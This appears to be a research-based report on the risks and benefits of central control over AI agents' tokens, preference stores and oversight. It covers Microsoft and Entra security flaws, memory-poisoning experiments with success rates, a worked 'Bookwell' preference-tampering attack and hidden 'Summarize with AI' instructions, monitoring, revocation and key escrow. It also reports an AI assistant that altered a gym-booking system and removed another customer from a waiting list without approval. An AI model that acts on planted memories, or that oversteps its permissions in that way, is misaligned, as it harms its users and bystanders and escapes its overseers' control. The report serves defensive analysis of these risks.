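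A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes with the help of an alert its staff had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft did not work out until 26 June that someone was forging tokens with its key. Login tokens have no equivalent of the public logs where website owners can look for forged certificates.

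Microsoft's central position did help once it understood the problem. It invalidated the key for everyone in late June, and the group returned to phishing almost immediately, which suggests it had lost access. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. But when the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, despite investigating 46 theories. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023, told the board in November that this was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only the following March.

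A provider that signed tokens for agents would face the same danger. Drake's five-minute tokens work only with the agent's own hardware key. Like short-lived certificates, however, they do not protect against someone who has stolen the signing key, because the thief could forge tokens tied to a different hardware key. Drake therefore requires registrars to keep signing keys in secure hardware.

### Two flaws in Entra

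Researchers have since found two serious flaws in Entra, Microsoft's identity system for organisations. Neither is known to have led to an attack.

The first could have been worse than the stolen key. Each organisation has its own separate part of Entra, called a tenant. Microsoft's services used "Actor tokens" to act for users when talking to each other, and an old interface to Entra failed to check which tenant such a token came from. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the discoverer's account of the flaw, reports that a token from a test tenant could be used to impersonate any user in almost any other tenant, including its most powerful administrators. The attacker needed the target's tenant number, which was public, and an internal user number, which a program could guess in minutes to hours.

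The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. Requesting a token left no log, and neither did reading a victim's directory through the old interface, though changing anything usually did. The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal data, but its customers could not confirm this because an intruder who only read their directories would have left no logs for them to check.

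The second flaw came from a role Microsoft had created for managing agents, called Agent ID Administrator, whose holders were supposed to control only agents' identities. Silverfort found in February 2026 that they could also make themselves owners of other software's accounts in the same tenant, add a new password or key, and log in as that software, gaining any administrator rights it had. About 99% of the organisations Silverfort examined had at least one privileged software account, although few had assigned the new role to anyone.

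Silverfort thinks the flaw arose because Microsoft built agent identities on the accounts it already used for other software, so permission to manage one kind extended to the other. An attacker would have needed the role first and could not have crossed into another organisation, so the damage would have been far more limited than with the Actor tokens. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 9 April, 39 days after Silverfort reported it. Microsoft's customers did not have to install anything to get the fix for either flaw, but anyone running their own copy of the MCP Registry had to update it to get the May 2026 fixes.

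## Stores of users' preferences and personal context

An agent with a genuine identity, a valid token and the traveller's signed permission can still buy the wrong thing, because none of these includes her preferences. The agent reads those from a preference store.

### What a store holds

Some entries are preferences the traveller has stated, such as for an aisle seat. Others are spending limits, facts about her health and family, or guesses that software has made from her behaviour. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) adds temporary goals and limits on what an agent may do without asking. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a whole profile might be a single sentence, such as "The user is on a tight budget."

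*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates facts, which an agent uses as evidence in its reasoning, from preferences, which act as standing instructions. "Her sister lives in Porto" is a fact, while "Book through whichever site is cheapest" is a preference that affects every purchase until someone changes it.

The best evidence of what these stores contain comes from ChatGPT. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular users who had obtained their chat histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them, an average of roughly 32 each. Only 4% of the memories followed a request to remember something. The researchers identified these requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently.

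They then used a language model to sort the memories. It found personal data in 28% of them and psychological content in 52%, such as a user's fear of failing at big career decisions. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was to save such details only on request. The model's labels for personal data matched human checkers' labels 74% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

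### The Human Context Protocol

The Human Context Protocol (HCP) would move this information out of each company's product and into a store that the user governs. Shah, South and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, which comes with a working prototype. South also worked on the delegation tokens described earlier. In a position paper on the same idea, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, the group sets out the main design principles:

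- Preferences are ordinary sentences, so the traveller can read and edit them and any language model can use them.
- Sharing has a scope. A travel agent might see her seat preference without seeing her allergies.
- The store authenticates whoever asks, and she can revoke their access later.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is building a reference version. Its server connects the agent's language model to whatever software manages the memories, and offers tools for learning which kinds of preference exist, searching them and updating them. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report on a workshop about such stores, adds the access checks. With both sets of details, booking a hotel in Lisbon would go roughly like this:

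1. The agent asks the store for preferences about hotels and presents a token.
2. A policy service checks that the traveller has let this agent read her travel entries.
3. A program called a context router picks the entries the task needs and removes unrelated details.
4. The agent's language model receives those entries as text, together with her request.
5. A log records which agent read what, and when.
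6. If the agent learns something new, such as that she now wants a quiet room, it can add an entry.

Shah and colleagues object that each provider now infers what users want from their behaviour, and that users can do little to control the result or move it to another provider. These inferences can be wrong, since someone who always flies at six in the morning may do so because of their employer rather than by preference. Stanford HAI adds that companies which measure success by engagement learn what users react to, which may differ from what helps them over several years.

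These are good reasons to give users more control. However, each profile currently covers only part of a person's life, which limits what a thief can learn by stealing one, and Shah and colleagues' proposal would remove that limit.

### Owning and hosting

A store is called "user-owned" if the user makes its rules, whoever holds the data. The traveller could decide exactly which agents may read her store while one company keeps all its text on its servers, alongside that of ten million other people.

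Past experience suggests that most people would choose a company to host their HCP store. According to Stanford HAI, Solid-style pods, which are personal data stores that people can run themselves, have struggled partly because self-hosting is a nuisance. HCP could end up like email, with an open standard and a few very large hosts.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that users should avoid depending on cloud services that concentrate their data again. It calls for capable models that run on the user's own device, but acknowledges that these need further development. Until then, keeping the files on a laptop gives only partial protection, because an agent that relies on a cloud model has to send it every entry the agent uses.

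| | Provider-held memory | One portable hosted store | Files on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read everything | The provider | The host, unless only the user has the key | The user, and any program with access to the files |
| What one theft exposes | One product's profile of each user | A fuller profile of each user | One person's files |
| What one false entry affects | That provider's agent | Every agent with permission to read it | Every agent that uses the files |
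| Changing agents | Start again, or copy by hand | Give the new agent access | Give the new agent the files, if it can use them |
| When the servers fail | The agent probably stops too | Agents lose access to her preferences | The files still work, but a lost laptop may take them with it |

### Disclosure and inference

Encryption protects a preference store less well than hashing protects passwords or encryption protects a broker's tokens. The language model never sees the tokens, but it must read a preference to use it. The preference therefore has to leave the store as readable text, which anyone who breaks into the agent's systems can copy. Planted instructions might also get the agent to repeat what it has just read about a traveller's health, even if they could never extract a token from the broker.

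The harm also lasts longer, because the traveller can't replace a medical history the way users whose tokens leaked from Composio could replace those tokens by reconnecting their accounts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that someone who knows a person's values and weaknesses can choose the arguments most likely to work on them. A provider could use the same knowledge to shift its users' wishes gradually towards whatever it sells.

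*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) proposes tailoring the information released in each case to the requester's relationship with the user, purpose and need to know. An outside agent could query the store without copying the underlying records. This would limit what one request reveals, although the agent could still keep the answers.

Scopes are less effective against inference from combined facts. Suppose the traveller's grocery preferences exclude alcohol and soft cheese, her travel preferences rule out flights after June, and her shopping list includes a cot. None of these is a health entry, but anyone who sees all three can guess that she is pregnant. A thief might have to breach three companies to work this out if each held a separate profile, but a single store holds all the facts in one place.

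*Paying to Know* (2026) warns that an agent's model of its user can leak how much she is willing to pay. A hotel that learns her limit is £250 has less reason to offer her a room for £190. The delegation token described earlier has the same weakness, because an airline must read the limit to enforce it.

### One changed line

Silent alteration can cost money even if nobody steals a token. Suppose the traveller lets her agent spend up to £250 on a hotel, and her store contains the line "Book through whichever site is cheapest." Someone gets this changed to "Prefers to book through Bookwell, even if it costs a bit more." Bookwell, a fictional site, charges £238 for a room available elsewhere at £190.

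The agent books through Bookwell. Its token is valid, and the broker allows the payment because £238 is under the limit. The registry confirms that the agent is genuine, and the delegation token correctly records the user's request for a hotel. If she has to approve the purchase, she sees a room in Lisbon within her budget and clicks "yes". The broker's log looks normal. She has lost £48, and may lose more on her next trip because the line is still there. If 100,000 people with the same line each made one such booking, they would overpay by £4.8 million in total.

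The spending limit caps her loss only if the agent cannot edit it. If the limit is kept in the preference store, a second edit could raise it to £2,500. Spending limits therefore belong with the broker, which can refuse a payment regardless of what the agent has read. A rule against the Bookwell line is harder to write, because some customers do prefer a more expensive site.

Stored preferences can also cause errors without an attacker. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent can come to treat a preference for fast checkout, built up over many conversations, as permission to skip confirming a purchase. Tests of agents tend to miss this because they reward following preferences more closely. The survey found no test that gave credit for declining to apply a lapsed preference.

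One safeguard is to record where each entry came from. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that tracks which documents informed an AI's answer, who wrote them and whether anyone has tampered with them since. A similar record could show that the Bookwell line came from a web page, but the agent or the traveller would have to check the record before paying.

### Experiments on corrupted memory

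*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a false memory gets into a store and then affects what the assistant does. The study used 700 pairs, each made up of a document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory about the user. Six models read the documents with planted content added. For 400 of the false memories, the researchers then tested whether the assistant retrieved and acted on them in a new conversation without the document.

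The table shows the range across the six models when the later request was related to the false memory. The first row covers models that wrote their own memories. In the other rows, a separate program chose which memories to retrieve.

| Stage | False memories about preferences and behaviour | False memories meant to change an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Retrieved later, if stored | 90–95% | 94–98% |
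| Acted on, if retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three stages | 41–74% | 3–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to plant memories in, and memories aimed at commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant. When the later request was unrelated to the planted memory, the full attack worked at most 5% of the time. A false memory about hotels would therefore usually have no effect until the traveller wanted a hotel. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be easier or harder to attack.

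*MemPoison* (2026) found a similar weakness in ten agents. The agents got 91–97% of tasks right with clean memory, but corrupted memory shifted 55–67% of their responses towards the attacker's target when there were no defences. False entries did more damage when they came through tools or other agents than through the user.

Some of the high success rates reflect favourable test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of MINJA, a 2025 attack reported to store over 95% of false entries and achieve its aim over 70% of the time on most datasets. A real user's store also contains many genuine entries, which make the agent less likely to use the false one.

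Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this competition in *MemoryDojo*. They ran agents through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, using five memory systems, and planted one instruction during the first task. In the travel tasks, the aim was to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. When memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the planted aim in 9–46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, if the researchers had tuned the instruction to that system. With untuned instructions, it did so in 8–21%.

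The researchers then filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before running a mix of four kinds of task. The rate per task fell to between 0 and 5%, but even a low rate adds up over a long sequence. With the worst-affected system, 45% of runs still included at least one later task that ended as the attacker intended.

The planted content also spread within the store, because some of the notes the agents saved on later tasks contained it too. A user who deleted the original might therefore not have removed every copy.

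Defences worked better for some models than others. Pulipaka and colleagues found that carefully tuned warnings in a model's instructions reduced the storing of false memories to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6, the warnings cut the rate for false memories about preferences and behaviour from 95% to 6%, but it rose to 65% when the attack was adapted to them.

Ordinary businesses already try to plant such memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to make AI assistants recommend them or remember them as a trusted source. The companies hid the instructions behind helpful-looking buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Microsoft did not report how many attempts worked, and some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot.

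All of these attacks reach the store through something the agent reads, so files on a laptop are vulnerable too. Centralisation mainly changes how many agents and customers a false entry can affect. The Bookwell line misleads every agent that reads it in a portable store, but only one company's agent if it is in a provider's own memory. An intruder at the host could also change the same line for every customer. But a host, unlike the owner of one laptop, might notice the same odd sentence in thousands of stores, much as Microsoft found its 50 examples by looking across email traffic.

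### Lock-in and compelled access

Users find it harder to leave a provider that holds their agent's memory. As the Social Science Research Council points out in *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025), a conversation with Claude does not carry over to ChatGPT unless the user copies it across. The more an agent has stored about its user, the worse a new one will seem at first.

HCP is meant to reduce this lock-in, but it needs the large providers to cooperate. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies best placed to build detailed profiles also gain the most from keeping them in-house. A host could also lock customers in if they could take their stored sentences when they left, but not the record of where each sentence came from and who may read it.

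A court or government could also compel a central host to hand over, in a single demand, what investigators would otherwise have to collect from several companies. If the files were on the traveller's laptop, she would probably at least know that someone had taken them. Stanford HAI describes people's exchanges with AI as currently "almost entirely unprotected" and suggests protection similar to the privilege that covers conversations with a lawyer.

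### Correcting everything in one place

One argument for a single store is that much of this information is already scattered across more places than anyone can check. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab takes this scattering as a starting point for its work on portable memory. The traveller might have one profile at OpenAI, another at Meta and several more at airlines and shops. To correct a wrong guess about her, she would have to find every copy, and a Dot does not let her delete memories one at a time.

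With a single store, the traveller could correct the guess once for every agent that reads the store. She could also realistically check all of its contents. Reading about 32 entries, the average in the ChatGPT study, would take a few minutes, though a store that covered her whole life would take longer. Stanford HAI also wants such stores to keep what users have declared separate from what software has inferred. An agent could then follow only instructions the traveller had confirmed, so the Bookwell line would have no effect until she approved it.

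These benefits depend on what providers do with their own copies. Revoking an agent's access stops it from reading the store again, but does not erase the sentences it has already received. If OpenAI and Meta also kept their own profiles, the portable store would be an extra copy, and probably the most complete one. British and EU data protection law lets people ask a company to delete their data, subject to exceptions. But the traveller would have to ask each company separately, which a single store was supposed to make unnecessary.

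## What central control gives overseers

With a single preference store, the traveller would need to correct a mistake about herself only once. People who have never used an agent may want central control too, because agents' mistakes can affect them. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, noted the next day that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it.

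The customer who lost their place might want to know whose agent did it. The company behind the booking system would want to know whether the agent had done the same elsewhere and how to stop it. They can't answer most of these questions from one system's records, but a party that saw agents' activity across many services might be able to.

### From identifiers to infrastructure

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has developed this idea with co-authors in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes three tools. An identifier attached to an agent's outputs shows that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and can block it. Activity logs keep a record for later investigation.

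*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) then set out a more detailed design for the identifier. Each ID would belong to an instance, roughly one user's session with an agent, because two copies of the same agent can behave differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID could link to safety information, past incidents and any other agents that the instance had created.

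Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, widened the proposal. They compare it to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and emergency lanes as well as trained drivers. Their additions include:

- Identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law can reach.
- Agent channels, which are separate entrances to a service for agents. The service can close them without shutting out people.
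- Oversight layers, which detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let someone step in.
- Incident reports from people and agents that have dealt with a harmful agent.
- Rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done.

None of the papers proposes a single operator for all these tools. Both 2024 papers recommend limited trials or further study before the tools become compulsory everywhere, partly because of privacy risks.

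### Knowing which agents exist

Nobody can oversee agents they don't know about. *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, notes that outsiders have little information even about the design and safety testing of the leading companies' agents. A central registry would at least provide a list of agents, a contact for each one and a way to warn operators when someone finds a flaw.

The main official guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), supports registries. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to keep a trusted registry, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. The comparison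 can reveal agents that staff have set up without telling anyone.

This can work inside a company, which controls its own network. On the open internet, nobody has a list of running agents to compare with the registry. Chan and colleagues were less strict in their paper on IDs. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, though a service that handles payments could limit how fast such agents work.

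A strict rule is harder to justify on the open internet, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are 10 million agents, 1,000 of them run by criminals. If 95% of the honest agents register but only 5% of the criminal ones do, the registry covers about 95% of all agents but only 50 of the 1,000 run by criminals. A shop that refused every unregistered agent would keep out 950 criminal agents and about 500,000 honest ones. A speed limit on unregistered agents would let more fraud through but inconvenience honest users much less.

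Criminals can avoid a registry by running agents on their own computers, or by having them use websites the way a person would. To catch them, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies could ask large customers whether they are running agents, and that banks or phone companies could refuse agents without identifiers. The paper also warns that, because a handful of cloud companies dominate the market, watching their customers would come close to watching much of society. It adds that if useful services accepted only agents from approved companies, users might have to put up with whatever logging those companies imposed.

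Chan and colleagues' remedy is free software that lets people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. They model it on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues website certificates automatically and for free. This would bring in many honest people who run their own agents, but it would also make false identities free.

Even companies may struggle to keep a complete list of agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards institute, warns that agents on employees' own machines are hard to manage from a central repository. Businesses that serve the public face a harder problem because they have little control over how their customers' agents identify themselves.

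### Tracing an act to someone responsible

*IDs for AI Systems* gives an example in which a fraudster tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several subagents, possibly through different AI companies, and each makes calls through a telephone service. An investigation would then go like this:

1. The telephone service records each subagent's ID with the call.
2. Victims complain, and the service tells the police.
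3. The police ask the AI companies for their logs, with a warrant if necessary.
4. The subagents' IDs link to the agent that created them, which leads to the fraudster.

No single company's ordinary records would show the whole chain. But Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get the same answer by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The fraudster could also choose an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone service requires them.

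For identity binding, a trusted intermediary could hold the traveller's name so that she doesn't have to show it to every airline. The intermediary would reveal it only when someone has a good reason to ask, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. This would add another third party to trust, and a thief who broke into it could learn who was behind each agent, but would not get access to anyone's accounts.

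An investigator also needs to know what happened between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every action and handover, with a separate lasting ID for each running copy of an agent, so investigators can tell otherwise identical subagents apart. It also recommends deciding in advance who is accountable for what. If five agents each contribute slightly to a bad payment, there may be no single decisive act to find.

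Tracing may not always need a registry. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which an investigator exposes the agent to distinctive content, called a canary, and the company that supplies the agent searches its systems for it. In tests on real agents, simple canary words gave near-perfect detection when nobody was trying to evade the search. If someone filters or rewrites what the agent reads, the canary has to be part of the text's meaning, so that removing it makes the agent worse at its task. The method depends on the supplier's cooperation, so it can't trace an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer and has no supplier.

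A trace can also lead to the wrong person. In one hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a company's purchasing agent uses. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Similarly, Chan and colleagues worry that an innocent user implicated by a forged ID may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault, so they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

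### Seeing patterns across many agents

Some harms can't be detected by watching any one agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) gives the example of agents that collude to keep prices high. Each agent's prices may look reasonable, but a monitor that sees all of them could notice that they move together. A million agents quickly moving their users' savings at the same time could also crash a market, even though any one of them may be harmless alone.

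A large supplier already has part of this view, because everything its agents read and write passes through its systems. Meta could notice if thousands of its Muse agents started altering gym bookings, but it could not see whether OpenAI's Dots were doing the same. Suppliers would have to share records or report to a common body before anyone could spot a pattern across them.

Such a body would not always need to store data, because it could check actions in real time and then discard the records. By early 2024, some cloud companies were already offering business customers language models with little or no logging, provided that they could check for abuse as it happened. Real-time monitoring catches only problems that are recognisable at once, such as a leaked password or a broken spending limit. Bias in agents that screen job applicants may become clear only after years and across many employers,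 so finding it would require logs that are kept after the agents themselves are gone.

Somebody then has to read the logs. An agent that acts once a second produces 86,400 entries a day, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need 240 hours to read them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' logs are often large, repetitive and loosely structured. They recommend automated analysis alongside human review, several independent monitors that check one another, and a ban on agents writing to the logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that people ignore warnings that come too often. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually do more of the checking, but the most capable ones cost more to run, and cheaper ones may miss more.

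A log detailed enough to reveal collusion will also reveal a great deal about users. Chan and colleagues point out that governments or suppliers could watch agents more easily than people, because the agents' activity passes through a central company. They suggest collecting less data about low-risk tasks and giving most overseers only statistics. An investigator who wanted a named person's records would have to show a compelling need or get a third party's approval.

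### One rule for every agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "a centralised policy decision point for each request", which is a program that other software consults before letting an agent do something. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company has no such program, and its customer support agent's permissions are approved only once, at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old approvals to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

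A central decision point also lets a company change a rule for all its agents at once. In another of the agencies' cases, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the evidence. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

The same guidance warns against single points of failure. It recommends overlapping defences, accepts decentralised identifiers as one way to identify agents, and says that agents should keep some functions working when others fail. This is consistent with a central decision point because the agencies are writing about control within one organisation. Each company that followed the advice would have its own decision point, so a fault in one would not directly stop another company's agents. The guidance therefore offers little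 support for a single broker that decides for ten million people.

NIST's work is also mainly about companies' own agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth, could identify agents, link them to users and log their actions. They asked the public how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Their first effort leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, such as an unfamiliar agent asking the airline for a seat.

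The proposal attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of them and still invites comments. (The page uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", to mean AI.) NIST has not yet settled on a design, even for companies' own agents.

Agent channels could extend some rules beyond a single company. If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, an airline could close its agent channel and keep selling tickets to people. Each service would control its own channel, so closing it would not require a central operator, although a shared warning system would help services react together. The closure would not stop agents that used the ordinary website.

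### How long a cancelled token keeps working

Suppose the traveller's agent starts deleting her email and she cancels its access. If the email provider validates tokens offline, it checks only their signature and expiry date, so it will keep accepting the agent's token until the token expires. A one-hour token will have 30 minutes left on average. At one deletion a second, the agent could delete 1,800 more messages, or up to 3,600 if it has just renewed the token.

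Checking every action with a central service almost removes the delay, but the service must never fail and must handle every action by every agent. If 10 million agents each act once a second, it must handle 10 million checks a second.

The first of two main compromises is to shorten the token's life. When someone cancels an agent's access, the issuer refuses to renew its token, and the agent stops when the current one expires. With five-minute tokens, the average delay falls to 150 seconds, but agents have to renew 12 times as often.

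The other compromise is to push revocation notices. The issuer keeps using hour-long tokens, but when someone cancels one, it immediately notifies the services that accept it. Each service keeps a list of cancelled tokens and removes each one when it would have expired anyway. A notice can go missing, though. If 99% of notices take effect in two seconds and the other 1% never arrive, the average number of acts after cancellation is

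0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,800 ≈ 20

The missing notices account for 18 of the 20. Combining notices with five-minute tokens would cut the average to between three and four acts.

The table compares these methods for 10 million agents that each act once a second. It assumes that agents renew their tokens only when they expire, and that services refuse requests they cannot check.

| Method | Average acts after cancellation | Load on the central service | Effect of a 10-minute central outage |
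|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long token, checked offline | 1,800 | About 2,800 renewals a second | One agent in six stops |
| Five-minute token, checked offline | 150 | About 33,000 renewals a second | Every agent stops within five minutes |
| Hour-long token with pushed notices | About 20 | About 2,800 renewals a second, plus notices | One agent in six stops, and new notices may not go out |
| Central check of every act | Almost none | 10 million checks a second | Every agent stops at once |

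A service could also choose the method according to the risk. If one act in a thousand is a payment or a deletion, checking only those would reduce the load from 10 million checks a second to 10,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour caution, recommending that services check each request, issue credentials that expire when the job is done, and remove extra permissions as soon as a subtask ends.

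Cancelling a token stops an agent at only one service. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a malfunctioning agent that spams discussion forums and overloads other websites. Each site can block it, but the agent then moves on to others. If several sites report the same ID to the company that runs the agent, the company can shut the agent down. This works only if the company responds, and it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's tokens.

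None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done. A rollback might have restored the gym customer's place on the waiting list, if nobody had taken the class in the meantime. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, because someone else would bear the consequences of their mistakes.

### Stopping the wrong agents

An overseer who can stop any agent can also stop honest ones by mistake. Suppose that 100 of the 10 million agents are dangerous on a particular day, and that a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one honest agent in 10,000. It would stop about 1,000 honest agents along with the 90 dangerous ones, so more than nine in ten of its stops would be mistakes. This may be tolerable if each stop lasts a minute while the user confirms what she wanted. It would be much worse if the agents were paying wages and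 an appeal took days.

An order to stop something can also spread further than its sender intended. Chan and colleagues recall that in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Internet providers use a system called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and BGP does not verify these claims. It has no central controller, so decentralisation alone does not prevent this kind of accident. An order to stop agents needs a verified sender and a limit on where it applies, whoever is allowed to send it.

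Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. A government could pressure a supplier to stop agents that help people organise a protest, or to reveal who owns those agents. Chan and colleagues list forced disclosure of users and government attempts to impose rules on particular agents among the risks of IDs. A dominant company could also refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs and call this a security measure.

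Overseers may also fail to do their job. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a 2009 study which found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A certificate for safe agents could be unreliable too if the certifier were paid by the companies it checked. When browser makers remove a certificate authority, outsiders can see the decision and dispute it. Orders to stop agents could be made public too, though an overseer might have to withhold the details until an attack was over.

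### Which benefits need custody

An overseer can do most of its work without custody of usable tokens.

| Benefit | What the central party needs | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which agents exist | Names, contacts and public keys | Swap a key and pose as an agent |
| Tracing an act | Records of who is behind each agent | Expose the owners |
| Seeing patterns | Activity records, or statistics drawn from them | Read what people's agents have been doing |
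| Enforcing one rule | The power to approve or refuse requests | Approve harmful requests, or refuse everything |
| Stopping an agent | The power to cancel tokens or IDs | Stop honest agents |

An intruder in any of these positions could do serious harm, and a detailed activity log might be as sensitive as a mailbox. But none of them requires the overseer to hold a token that gives access to the traveller's accounts.

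Custody is useful mainly when other services won't cooperate. A decision point can enforce the traveller's £250 limit only if the hotel's website or her bank consults it before taking the money. A broker that holds her payment credentials can enforce the limit even if the website doesn't consult it, because the agent can't pay without going through the broker. The broker can also stop the agent immediately by refusing to forward its requests, without waiting for a token to expire or a notice to arrive.

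That power ends once someone copies a token and uses it elsewhere. Composio found that the holder of a credential cannot always cancel it. If more services accepted orders to cancel tokens and consulted outside decision points, overseers would have less reason to want anyone to hold the tokens.

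## Key escrow and access for authorities

In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key so that an authority, such as the police, can use it later, normally without the owner's knowledge. The best-known plan was for the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip never came into wide use, but the dispute over it raised most of the questions an overseer should answer before asking for access to AI agents' stored tokens.

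### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clipper chip was a tamper-resistant component that encrypted phone calls. Each one contained a serial number, a device key of its own and a family key that it shared with every other Clipper chip. As Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, explain, officials split the device key into two parts when they programmed the chip. One part went to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury, and neither was any use alone. A wiretap would then go like this:

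1. Two phones agree on a session key, a fresh key for that one call.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its device key, and adds its serial number and a checksum. It encrypts the result with the family key and sends it along with the call. This is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
3. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt the call unless the field passes a check.
4. Police with a court order record the call and use the family key to read the serial number.
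5. They send both agencies a certificate that gives the serial number, the source of their legal authority and the date it ends.
6. Each agency releases its part of the device key. A special machine combines the parts, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.
7. The police erase the device key by the end of the authorised period and confirm this to both agencies.

Splitting the key between two agencies protected against a corrupt official at one of them, but much less against a forged request, because both agencies received the same certificate. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994), each agency had to release its part on receiving the certificate, and in federal cases a government lawyer could confirm the request afterwards. A defendant could not have evidence excluded because the police broke these rules.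 The device key could also decrypt every call the chip made, so procedure was the main limit on which calls the police decrypted.

### The government's case

In the early 1990s most phone calls had no encryption, so a Clipper phone would have protected its owner against everyone except the government. The chip's keys were 24 bits longer than those of the usual standard, which gave an attacker about 17 million times as many possible keys to try. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) presented the scheme as voluntary and said that it gave the police no new legal powers. Courts could already authorise wiretaps, and the government wanted those wiretaps to keep working.

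Denning and Smid argued that wiretaps had been essential in cases of terrorism, organised crime and corruption. They described extensive safeguards under which the people who programmed the chips could not hold key parts, the agencies that held the parts had no decryption machines, and nobody ever needed to see a key. Smid managed the scheme, and Denning had reviewed it for the government. They did not estimate how well the safeguards would work, and when they wrote in 1994 the agencies had not yet released a key in a real case.

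### Why Clipper failed

Critics immediately asked why criminals would use a phone whose calls the government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the safeguard meant to guarantee government access and still use the chip's encryption. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that this did not make users' calls any less secure, and that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would choose a simpler option, such as a device without escrow. This was a fair defence of the chip, but it conceded the critics' point that criminals could simply use other devices.

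In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) thinks the Clipper plan would have failed even with a sounder chip. Clipper required special hardware, while software could increasingly encrypt calls for almost nothing. AT&T made the only full product, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000, and the government had to promise to buy many of them. The store of device keys would also have become a more attractive target with every phone sold.

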